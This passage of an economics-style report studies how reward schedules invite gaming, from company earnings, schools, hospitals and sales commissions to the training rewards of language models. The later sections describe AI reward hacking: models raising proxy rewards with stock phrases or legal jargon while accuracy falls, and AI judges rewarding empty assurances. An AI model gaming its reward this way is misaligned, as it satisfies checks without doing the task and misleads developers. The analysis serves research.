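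Shore also fitted a model of executives' choices to the data to estimate how much the pressure reduces earnings. In the model, average earnings per share would be 0.80 standard deviations higher if executives had no reason to care about the short-term share price, and 0.62 higher if there were no analysts. These estimates depend on the assumption that borrowing from the future is costly to the company. The evidence for that is mixed, since share prices fell significantly after upward forecast shocks only among large companies, and only at the 10% level.

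### After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron collapsed after an accounting scandal in late 2001, and similar scandals followed at WorldCom and elsewhere. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts. They could go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The act also restricted the other work auditors could do for their clients and required companies to report each year on their internal controls.

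In 2015, Gilliam and colleagues found that the jump at zero profit had disappeared after the law. Burgstahler and Chuk regard this as strong evidence that earnings management had caused the jump, because researchers were still scaling and selecting their data in the same way. Degiannakis and colleagues, however, found jumps at zero in American data from 2000 to 2020, in both earnings and changes in earnings. They suggest that Gilliam and colleagues' sample was too small to detect the jump.

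The two findings support the same view of earnings management for incompatible reasons. Scaling is a poor explanation for the jump if it vanished in 2002, but if it never vanished, that argument fails and the case has to rest on other evidence, such as Burgstahler and Chuk's unscaled graphs. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the 2000-2020 sample includes some years from before the law. A large jump in those years could show up in the combined data even if little of it remained later. Testing the years after 2002 separately, with samples of equal size before and after, would be more informative.

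Degiannakis and colleagues sort all the results by size, fit a smooth curve to them, and compare the actual distribution with the one the curve implies. This avoids having to choose a bin width, but their finding still depends on how well the curve describes unmanipulated earnings.

Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2007), in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World*, compared quarterly reports from before the scandals with those from 2003 to mid-2006. They found that fewer companies met the forecast exactly or beat it by a single cent in the later period. Managers also relied less on discretionary accruals to reach forecasts and more on guiding analysts to lower their forecasts. Bartov and Cohen agreed that the use of accruals had declined but found that guidance had declined too, so the increase in guidance is uncertain.

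The reward also changed. Before the scandals, share prices rose when a company met its forecast or beat it by up to a cent, even after allowing for the earnings news. Afterwards this premium disappeared, and the premium for beating the forecast by more than a cent shrank. Investors had probably become suspicious of narrow successes. Koh and colleagues think the suspicion may have been misplaced, because meeting the forecast had become a better predictor of future cash flow. A weaker reward would fit the more recent research mentioned at the start of this report, which describes the jump at the forecast as disappearing.

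Several studies that Degiannakis and colleagues review suggest that companies replaced accounting tricks with cuts to real spending after 2002, because regulators have less say over whether a company advertises or repairs a machine. One found that the use of accruals later returned to its earlier level. A British study found no significant change in either method after auditing rules there became stricter.

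If companies switch from adjusting accruals to cutting real spending, the jump at the cutoff could disappear without any reduction in the distortion. Degiannakis and colleagues cite evidence that companies can hit a cutoff precisely with accruals but not by manipulating their cash flow. Suppose 100 companies are each one cent short. If they all adjust their accruals after the quarter ends, all 100 can land exactly on the cutoff. If they cut advertising during the quarter instead, they have to guess how much they will need. Suppose each aims to gain two cents but is equally likely to gain zero, one, two, three or four. On average, 20 companies still miss by a cent, 20 land on the cutoff, and 60 end up one to three cents past it. The surplus at the cutoff falls from 100 to 20, although every company has cut its advertising. The cuts may also do more harm than the accounting changes, because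 the company loses sales as well as misleading its investors.

The jump's disappearance could therefore mean that companies game their earnings less, that they do it less precisely, or that they get analysts to lower their forecasts instead. Advertising and research budgets would help to distinguish these explanations, as would changes in forecasts in the weeks before each report. If companies had stopped gaming, those that beat the forecast by a few cents should show no unusual cuts to these budgets, and analysts should not lower their forecasts more often for companies that go on to beat them narrowly.

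Comparing annual and quarterly results is another way to test why the gap at zero closed. In the United States, auditors audit a company's annual accounts but only review its quarterly ones, a lighter check. If stricter auditing closed the gap, the gap should have narrowed more in annual results than in quarterly ones, whereas if investors had stopped caring about small losses, it should have closed in both. A gap that persisted only in quarterly results would suggest that companies still manage their earnings where auditors look less closely.

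## Looking for gaming away from the cutoff

Emergency waits, exam scores and company earnings all have cutoffs, so researchers knew where to look for gaming. When a reward rises smoothly with performance, they have no cutoff to check. Suppose a health service pays clinics for every minute they cut from a visit, and each clinic responds by recording its visits as four minutes shorter than they were. As in the school model, the whole graph moves without changing shape, so no one can tell from the records alone whether the visits really got four minutes shorter.

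In symbols, if h is the observed distribution and h₀ the counterfactual, then h(y) = h₀(y + 4). But for any other shift s, including zero, there is an equally smooth h₀ for which h(y) = h₀(y + s). Assuming that the counterfactual is smooth is enough to detect a response at a cutoff, but here it does not rule out any value of s.

Searching for spikes skews the collection of known cases. If 40 of 100 organisations with step rewards and 40 of 100 with smooth rewards game their results, researchers who search for spikes might catch 30 of the 40 in the first group and none in the second. Their list would contain 30 cases of gaming, all at cutoffs, and readers could easily conclude that cutoffs cause gaming. Spikes are good evidence that people respond to step rewards, but they cannot show that people respond less to smooth ones.

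### Finding a shift that leaves no spike

An outside measure can reveal a uniform shift, but it has to be more accurate than it would at a cutoff. If every postmark in the permit office's town were a day late, the postmarks would still show no spike at day 30, so they would still expose a false one in the office's records. When the shift is uniform, a constant error in the outside measure looks exactly like gaming. If door sensors start timing patients in the car park, four minutes before they reach the clinic, honest clinics will seem to under-report each visit by four minutes.

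Researchers therefore usually compare changes instead of levels. Figures from North Carolina in *Status versus Growth* (Ladd and Lauen, 2009) show why. In 2007, 63% of the state's eighth-graders were above grade level in maths on the state test, but only 34% were proficient on a low-stakes national test. Most of that gap may have nothing to do with gaming, because the state's pass mark was roughly as hard as the national test's lower "basic" level. It would be more suspicious if the state pass rate rose by ten points while the share reaching an equally hard mark on the national test rose by two.

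A change in the reward provides another test. In the school model, a smooth reward shifts scores by b/k, so doubling the payment per point doubles the shift and raises the average score. Since averages rise for many reasons, the test is much stronger if the reward changes in some places and not others, as when 14 English trusts stopped working to the four-hour standard. It works best alongside an outside measure. If the payment per minute doubles and recorded visits become four minutes shorter while sensor times fall by one minute, the other three minutes of the recorded reduction are probably false.

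### Carrying a response to another schedule

Responses are visible at a cutoff, so it would be useful if they could predict the response to a smooth reward. In the school model, the reward at the cutoff moves scores by up to D = √(2B/k), so k = 2B/D² and the predicted shift under a smooth reward is bD²/(2B). If a reward of B = 50 moves scores by up to D = 10 points, a payment of b = 0.5 per point should raise every score by half a point.

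This prediction depends on how the cost grows with the size of the shift, which cannot be inferred from the spike. The table gives three possible costs of raising a score by d points. With a reward of 50 at the cutoff, all three give a reach of exactly 10 points, and therefore the same spike and gap.

| Cost of raising a score by d points | Shift at 0.5 per point | Shift at 6 per point |
|---|---|---|
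| d²/2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 18 + 0.32d² | None | 9.4 |
| 5d | None | As far as the test allows |

The second row includes a fixed effort of 18 for every score a teacher changes, however small the change. This covers tasks such as finding the paper and altering it convincingly. That effort is worthwhile for a reward of 50 but not for a fraction of a point. Institutions also make some fixed efforts once, rather than for each score. English hospitals that bought software to track the four-hour limit would still have it under a different target, so responding to a new schedule might take them less effort than responding to the old one did.

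The risk of detection can also change with the reward schedule, because inspectors can look for a break in the records beside a cutoff, as they did at English ambulance services, only if there is a cutoff. Suppose that half the cost in the table's first row is the risk that an inspector notices a spike. A smooth reward removes that risk, which halves the cost and doubles the shift to one point per pupil. A researcher who applied the original estimate to the smooth reward would predict too little gaming.

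People can also care about reaching a cutoff for its own sake. Kuhn and Yu studied accelerating commissions, which pay a higher rate once sales pass a threshold. They argue that sales teams adopt these thresholds as shared goals and take satisfaction in reaching them. A commission schedule without thresholds would not produce that part of the response.

An estimate is safest to apply to a new schedule when that schedule covers the same institutions and calls for changes of a size that researchers have already seen. Data from a second schedule also help, because researchers can use them to test the assumed cost curve.

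### Patients who stay until the payment jumps

American long-term care hospitals provide the most intensive form of recovery care, mostly to patients who come straight from an ordinary hospital. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, used to pay them by the day. *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) studies the schedule that replaced this. Under the new schedule, Medicare paid about $1,380 a day up to a threshold that depended on the diagnosis and averaged 22.6 days. The payment then jumped by about $13,600, and further days earned nothing. Officials had wanted to pay a fixed sum per patient, but added the daily rate for short stays so that hospitals could not collect the full sum and discharge patients almost at once.

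On the day of the jump, the share of patients leaving rose from about 2% to 9%, and it stayed high for another seven to ten days. Under the old daily payment, discharges had not bunched at these lengths of stay.

The permit office had a shortage just after day 30, but the hospitals had hardly any shortage of discharges just before the threshold. A patient ten days short of the threshold will probably reach it, so a hospital already has a reason to keep that patient. This spreads the shortage thinly over the days before the threshold. A researcher who looked for missing mass only in the last few days would overlook many patients whose stays the hospitals had extended.

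Einav and colleagues therefore modelled the hospital's daily choice to keep the patient, discharge them to their home or a less intensive facility, or send them back to an ordinary hospital or to a hospice. The choice depends on the payment, the hospital's costs, the patient's health and the value of being able to decide again tomorrow. The researchers fitted this model to discharges and deaths under both schedules and then simulated schedules without the jump. The table gives averages per patient, with the length of stay measured from admission.

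| Schedule | Days in the hospital | Paid to the hospital | Medicare's total, including later care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, with the jump | 26.8 | $27,953 | $47,796 |
| Higher daily rate, same final sum | 24.9 | $28,316 | $47,877 |
| Same daily rate, lower final sum | 22.3 | $16,024 | $35,399 |
| Compromise that protects hospitals | 25.0 | $26,313 | $45,691 |
| Estimated cost per day, for up to 60 days | 40.4 | $35,546 | $51,851 |

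Raising the daily rate saves Medicare nothing, because the savings from shorter stays only offset the higher rate. Lowering the final sum saves a quarter of the total but leaves hospitals with a small loss. Some might close or cut quality in response, and the model covers neither possibility. The compromise pays hospitals the same as before if they change nothing. It saves about $2,100 per patient and raises hospitals' profits by about 5%.

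The last schedule has no jump and would leave no spike at the old threshold, yet patients are predicted to stay almost two weeks longer than under the schedule that produced the spike. The size of this predicted increase is doubtful, however, because stays averaged only 26.6 days when Medicare did pay by the day, from 2000 to 2002. Einav and colleagues reconcile the two figures by letting patients' health follow a different course in each period, and they acknowledge that this difference may partly reflect changes in medical technology or administration. The forecasts for schedules that still stop paying near the old threshold are more believable because they require less extrapolation.

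All these simulations assume that hospitals would admit the same patients, that a day of care costs the same for everyone and that death rates would not change. The last assumption has some support, because Einav and colleagues found no clear sign that the jump in payment affected deaths among these patients, about 30% of whom die within 90 days of admission.

Who is admitted turned out to matter more than when they leave. A later study, *Long-Term Care Hospitals* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney 2023), examined what happened when such hospitals opened in new areas. Most of their patients would otherwise have gone to skilled nursing facilities, which provide medically similar care for much less money, and the patients were no better off. The researchers estimate that Medicare could save about $4.6 billion a year by not allowing discharges to long-term care hospitals. The compromise schedule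 would save about $250 million a year, at roughly 120,000 stays. The spike in discharges led researchers to a real distortion, but the graph did not show the admissions problem, which was about eighteen times as expensive.

### Two targets in the same schools

In North Carolina, researchers can compare a cutoff for each pupil with a reward for average progress. From 1996-97, the state judged schools mainly by how much their pupils' scores grew in a year. Every teacher in a school received $750 if the school achieved the expected growth and $1,500 if it did considerably better. From 2002-03, the same schools also had to meet the federal proficiency target.

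Under the growth system, a point gained by any pupil counted equally, but bonuses depended on the school reaching a set average. Any spike would therefore appear in schools' average growth, not in pupils' scores.

Ladd and Lauen used about 4.5 million pairs of consecutive yearly results to compare pupils' gains after a school missed one of its two targets with gains after it met both. Their estimates allow for lasting differences between schools and between pupils. The table gives pupils' gains, in standard deviations, relative to those of schoolmates who had been just above grade level.

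| Score the year before | Missed growth target: maths | Missed growth target: reading | Missed proficiency target: maths | Missed proficiency target: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 below grade level | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.47 | +0.17 |
| Up to 0.5 below | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 above | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| More than 1.5 above | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

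After missing the proficiency target, schools seem to have shifted help from strong pupils to weak ones, particularly in reading. After missing the growth target, they raised the scores of the strongest pupils in both subjects and of the weakest in maths. The published version, *Status versus growth* (2010), likewise concludes that only the proficiency target lowered the reading scores of higher performers.

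The largest figure in the table is less impressive than it looks, because it applies to the fewer than 1% of pupils who were that far behind in maths. The reading gain for the weakest pupils after a missed proficiency target almost disappeared when Ladd and Lauen compared each pupil's progress with that of pupils who had started with the same score. The gains of the strongest pupils under growth pressure remained in this comparison.

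The growth results also qualify the school model, in which a smooth reward raises every pupil's score equally. That prediction holds only if every score is equally hard to raise. If k varies between pupils, each pupil's score shifts by b/k, so schools raise scores most where a point takes the least effort. Ladd and Lauen anticipated this, so they did not predict which pupils would gain under the growth system.

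Their method cannot detect a shift that all pupils share, because it compares pupils with others in the same school and measures scores relative to the state average for the year. If every school in North Carolina had coached every pupil to gain an extra five points, none of the figures in the table would change. The rewards also depended on these same tests, so the gains could be learning or preparation for the tests.

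### Jensen's case for linear pay

The economist Michael Jensen thought that companies should remove cutoffs from pay. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a common bonus plan in which managers earn nothing extra until they reach 80% of their budget target, then a lump sum, then more for each further gain up to a cap at around 120%. Managers close to the 80% mark bring later sales forward. One manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to record the sales in time, then finished them in a warehouse at great expense. Managers who are certain to miss the mark have a reason to take a "big bath", making current results even worse so that later ones look better, and those who have reached the cap also gain by delaying profit.

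Some gaming happens far from any cutoff. The researcher Nair described similar behaviour under sales quotas to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011). Salespeople who have already made their quota may postpone further sales, and those with no chance of making it may postpone their effort. A graph of sales near the quota would not show either group.

Jensen also criticizes how companies set targets, because managers whose bonuses depend on beating the budget gain by understating what they can achieve. A regional sales head at a drinks company forecast low demand to get an easy target, and the region ran out of its main product during the holiday season.

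Under Jensen's proposal, pay is a straight line, a + bx, where x is the result. The budget does not appear in the formula, so a manager gains nothing by lying about it. Moving $1 million of sales from next January to this December adds $b million to this year's pay and takes the same amount from next year's. The proposal works only if the company fixes the line in advance, because demanding more after a good year would bring back the ratchet effect.

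The line relating pay to results must also be straight, because a curve gives managers a reason to shift results between years even if it has no jumps. In Jensen's example, a manager earns $12,000 for a year exactly on target, $10,000 for a year at 80% and $20,000 for a year at 120%. Alternating between 80% and 120% pays an average of $15,000 a year, so the manager gains by making steady results look erratic.

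Chrysler introduced a plan of this kind for its dealers in January 2001. It paid dealers a bonus on every car they sold in a month, at a rate that depended on their total sales. The rate was zero below about 75% of the monthly target, $150 from there up to the target, $250 from the target to about 110%, and $500 above that. A dealer with a target of 100 who sells 100 cars in both April and May earns $50,000. Postponing 20 of April's sales to May raises that to $72,000, or to $69,500 if five of those customers buy elsewhere. Chrysler's sales fell by 18% that April, while industry sales fell by 10%. Jensen blames the plan, and dealers said they had cut their orders after falling behind. But one bad month is weak evidence of how much the plan contributed.

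Jensen's estimate of the benefits is even weaker. He thinks fixing these systems could often raise productivity by 50 to 100%, but he relies heavily on one man's records of a machine shop, published in 1952.

Jensen also concedes that linear pay leaves a reason to overstate results, since every extra dollar of reported profit still raises pay. Auditors have to prevent that under any pay scheme. Removing the payment for reaching a target may not stop people from lying either. Jensen cites an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues in which people reported their own performance. Among those who had narrowly missed a goal, 48% lied when reaching it earned a payment, and 34.8% lied when it did not. Among people in similar circumstances who were told only to do their best, 14.8% lied.

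### Software deals and accelerating commissions

The best evidence for Jensen's point about curves comes from business software. Vendors usually pay salespeople a commission rate that rises with their total sales for the quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019) gives a typical scale of 2% for sales of $100,000, 5% for $500,000, 8% for $1 million and up to 25% for $8 million.

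Suppose each rate applies to all of a quarter's sales, and a salesperson has two deals worth $550,000 each. If they close in different quarters, the commission is 5% of each, or $55,000 in total. If a 10% discount persuades the second customer to sign early, both deals fall in the same quarter and the commission is 8% of $1,045,000, or $83,600. The salesperson earns $28,600 more, which the company pays on top of losing $55,000 in revenue.

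Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software company timed deals to suit their commission and accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close. The mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes data on almost 8,000 deals, averaging around $350,000 each, made by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if the deal had closed a quarter earlier or later. At about 1,100 deals a year, the loss is roughly $23 million to $31 million annually.

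That calculation helps answer a reader with 25 years in the industry, who replied to Kwak that most of the discounts are caused by executives chasing quarterly results, not salespeople chasing commission. Pressure from executives should affect the whole sales force at the end of a quarter. It does not easily explain why discounts would follow each salesperson's own commission, which depends on what that person has already sold.

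A graph of closing dates could have shown that salespeople were moving deals between quarters, but Larkin needed the prices to measure what this cost. The 6% to 8% loss does not account for any benefits of the plan. Kwak notes that accelerating commissions may make salespeople work hard enough to justify the loss, and that experienced salespeople would probably suspect that any replacement was a pay cut.

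### Effort that no measure records

A linear commission would have removed the software salespeople's reason to move deals, but it would not have given them a reason to do work that earns no commission, such as helping a colleague's customer. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) developed this objection in their multitask model, in which a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. Pay in the model is linear, so the problem does not come from a cutoff.

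For example, suppose a teacher has 30 hours a week and cares equally about the skills on a test and everything else that a class should learn. If the teacher spends x hours on tested skills and receives a bonus of b for each of those hours through higher scores, the teacher chooses x to maximise

30 ln x + 30 ln(30 − x) + bx

Without a bonus, the best choice is 15 hours for tested skills and 15 for the rest. With b = 1.5, it is 20 and 10, and with b = 3.75, it is 24 and 6. Every pupil's score rises, and nobody falsifies anything. The pupils know more of what is on the test, but even the smaller bonus cuts the time they spend on everything else by a third.

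If the school shares the teacher's priorities, the bonus in this example can only do harm, because the teacher's hours are fixed. If it also led the teacher to work longer, it might do more good than harm. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the reward for a measurable task should be weaker when other tasks compete for the same effort and are hard to measure. Sometimes a fixed salary is best. An employer can also put the measurable tasks in a separate job, so that a strong reward for them does not draw effort away from the other tasks.

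Jensen also warns against paying managers for their return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what they have invested. Suppose capital costs 10% a year. A $1,000 investment that returns 40% leaves $300 after that cost, while a $10,000 investment that returns 20% leaves $1,000. A manager whose pay rises in a straight line with the percentage will make the first investment and refuse the second, although the company would gain most from making both.

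Linear pay is therefore most attractive where one measure covers nearly everything that matters and auditors can check it. Selling software comes closer to this than teaching does. Where the measure leaves out a lot, researchers can detect the loss only by examining an outcome that isn't rewarded, such as science results in a district that pays only for reading and maths. If the district starts paying for science too, they need a new outside measure.

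## Reading the reward used to train a model

A training run also has a reward schedule, which developers usually write as a formula in a paper or a few lines of code. A reader can use it to find out what they score, whether the score is smooth, and where they cut it, cap it or turn it into pass/fail.

Developers often score less of a model's output than one might expect. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model has to put its final answer between two markers, and a program checks whether that answer exactly matches the correct one. The model gets the full reward for a lucky guess and nothing for a careful solution with a slip in the last line.

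Developers can also turn a measure with many values into a reward with only two. Suppose a model writes a program and the developers run 20 tests on it. If they reward each test passed, the reward rises in small steps. If they reward only programs that pass all 20, a program that passes 19 gets the same reward as one that passes none. A spike at 20 would be poor evidence of gaming, though, because every correct program passes all the tests.

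Many training methods also rescale the scores before using them, which can remove part of a reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to pick the better of two stories. A judge earned one point for a correct verdict, and a second if most of its verdicts on the pair were correct whichever story came first. The training method compared each verdict's score only with the scores of other verdicts on the same stories in the same order, then divided the differences by their spread. Within such a group, the bonus doubled either every correct score or none of them, so the division cancelled it. As a result, training gave the judges almost no incentive to be consistent, although the scoring formula appears to reward consistency.

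### Reward models learned from human preferences

Helpfulness and good writing have no answer key. Developers therefore ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each response a score r. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Developers then train the main model to write responses that score highly.

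This reward is smooth, so there is no reason to expect a spike, but models can still learn to raise it without giving better answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the signs of overoptimisation in early chat models.

To detect overoptimisation, researchers compare the proxy reward with a gold reward, a more trusted score that plays no part in training. They also need to measure how far training has moved the model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

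KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers every possible response. If the two models behave identically, the KL divergence is zero. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two responses and training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

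### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead of people to provide the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

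They optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making high-scoring responses more likely. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

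R is the gain over the starting model. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gold reward peaks at α²/4β. The KL divergence depends only on n. If we rank all possible responses from 0 to 1 by proxy score, the best of n has probability density nu^(n−1) at rank u. Putting this density into the definition of KL divergence gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

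Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 responses.

| Responses generated (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses. Increasing the number of responses from 147 to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computing and loses a third of the gain, while the proxy score of the chosen response keeps rising.

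For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying reward formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

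Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so one could optimise against them for longer.

Random errors in the proxy do not easily explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal variance, the gold reward would keep rising at half the rate of the proxy. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

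### Later tests of the curves

At least one test has since used human ratings in place of the artificial gold reward, though only for the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used texts that several people had rated, including summaries and translations. They gave more weight to texts with high proxy scores and calculated how much the average human rating rose. For small changes, their theory gives a gain of A√KL + B·KL, which is the best-of-n curve with α = A and β = −B. This formula predicted the gains on held-out texts better than the simpler rules they tried. They tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, about half that of picking the better of two responses. The result supports the early rise, and Choi and colleagues warn against reading a negative B as a forecast of decline.

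Selecting by an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every response by the same amount. It still ranks responses correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions the true reward from best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

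A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) got worse almost from the start of training. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test examples dropped from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. In the final comparison, training had turned 141 of 320 answers from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, and the responses contained more citations and legal jargon. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one proxy can be much too loose for another.

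How far one can safely optimize against a reward model depends partly on how much preference data it learned from. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The sensible KL limit therefore grows with that logarithm, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons ruled out growth in proportion to the data or its square root. The exact formula was less clear, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The gold reward was again a model, this time a much larger one.

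Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold reward. On that formula, going from three rounds to nine would add as much as going from one to three. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) confirmed that overoptimisation shrinks from round to round, but found that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

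The curves also appear when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on preferences, and used an AI judge's verdicts as the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve. The rise and fall in gold reward are therefore better established than the exact equation.

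Results from Raychev and colleagues suggest that a reward model's accuracy may not predict how well it will hold up in training. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, models trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak gold ratings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the model's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. With a reasoning judge, larger models also peaked sooner, the largest at about step 130 and the next largest at about step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that model size hardly affected the peak, but they measured distance by KL divergence, not steps, so larger models may cover the same distance in fewer steps.

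The gold judge in these experiments was an AI model of the same family and also answered immediately, which may have favoured the similar judges. A different AI judge preferred the stories from the runs with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories at the peak shared the same opening line. A run can therefore get a high gold rating despite a change that readers would probably notice at once.

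### Pass/fail rewards and mixed groups

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check answers, so developers don't need a reward model. A correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. A graph of these scores has only two bars, so it can't show bunching. But the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, varies smoothly.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, generates several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. If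 all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size of the update also depends on how evenly the group splits between correct and incorrect answers. With k correct answers out of eight, the size is proportional to √(k(8 − k))/8, which is largest when four are correct. The table combines the two effects, assuming that correct and incorrect answers differ equally on every problem.

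| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average update, compared with a pass rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 57.0% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 99.2% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 57.0% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 6% |

The model therefore learns most from problems of medium difficulty, much as teachers focused on pupils near the pass mark. Larger groups help only up to a point. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems that a model had attempted 64 times each. Groups of eight would give no signal 44% of the time, and groups of 64 would give none 17% of the time. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which concentrates learning even more on problems of medium difficulty.

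*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case by training a model on 190 problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The learning signal vanished, and the updates came mainly from a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

This concentration is not itself gaming. If the check is sound, a model that used to solve a problem half the time and now always solves it has improved as much as its pass rate has. The schedule causes a distortion by affecting which problems the model learns from, but gaming begins only when a model satisfies the check without doing the task. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a current example, in which AI judges gave high marks on a criterion to empty assurances or generic safety advice that contained none of the required content.

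### Filtering problems by difficulty

Groups without a signal still take computing time, so developers try to avoid them. *DAPO* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this raised pass rates on the hardest problems fastest, but required generating 3.5 times as many answers. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid the extra generation by first predicting each problem's difficulty, then generating answers only for problems with intermediate predicted pass rates. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests stricter limits, such as keeping only problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8.

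These limits are cutoffs, so a graph of the selected problems' pass rates would have sharp edges at 0.2 and 0.8. The edges would come from leaving cases out, not from bunching, as with the permit office's exempted applications.

A pass rate from a few attempts is also a rough estimate. With eight attempts per problem, a filter that keeps pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 rejects a problem with a true pass rate of 0.3 about 26% of the time and keeps one with a true pass rate of 0.1 about 19% of the time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied this effect when problems are labeled hard if their pass rate is 0.1 or less. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, two sets of hard problems selected the same way shared only 63% to 73% of their combined problems. Reaching 90% would take an estimated 242 attempts. Most of the disagreement concerned problems close to the cutoff.

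Chakma and colleagues found that a small model improved on some of the hardest problems, which earlier researchers had described as unlearnable, about a third as fast as it did on problems classed as learnable. Of 218 problems that had earned no reward in at least one training run, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. Discarding every problem with no successes so far can therefore remove some that the model could still learn from.

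### Capped rewards and rubrics

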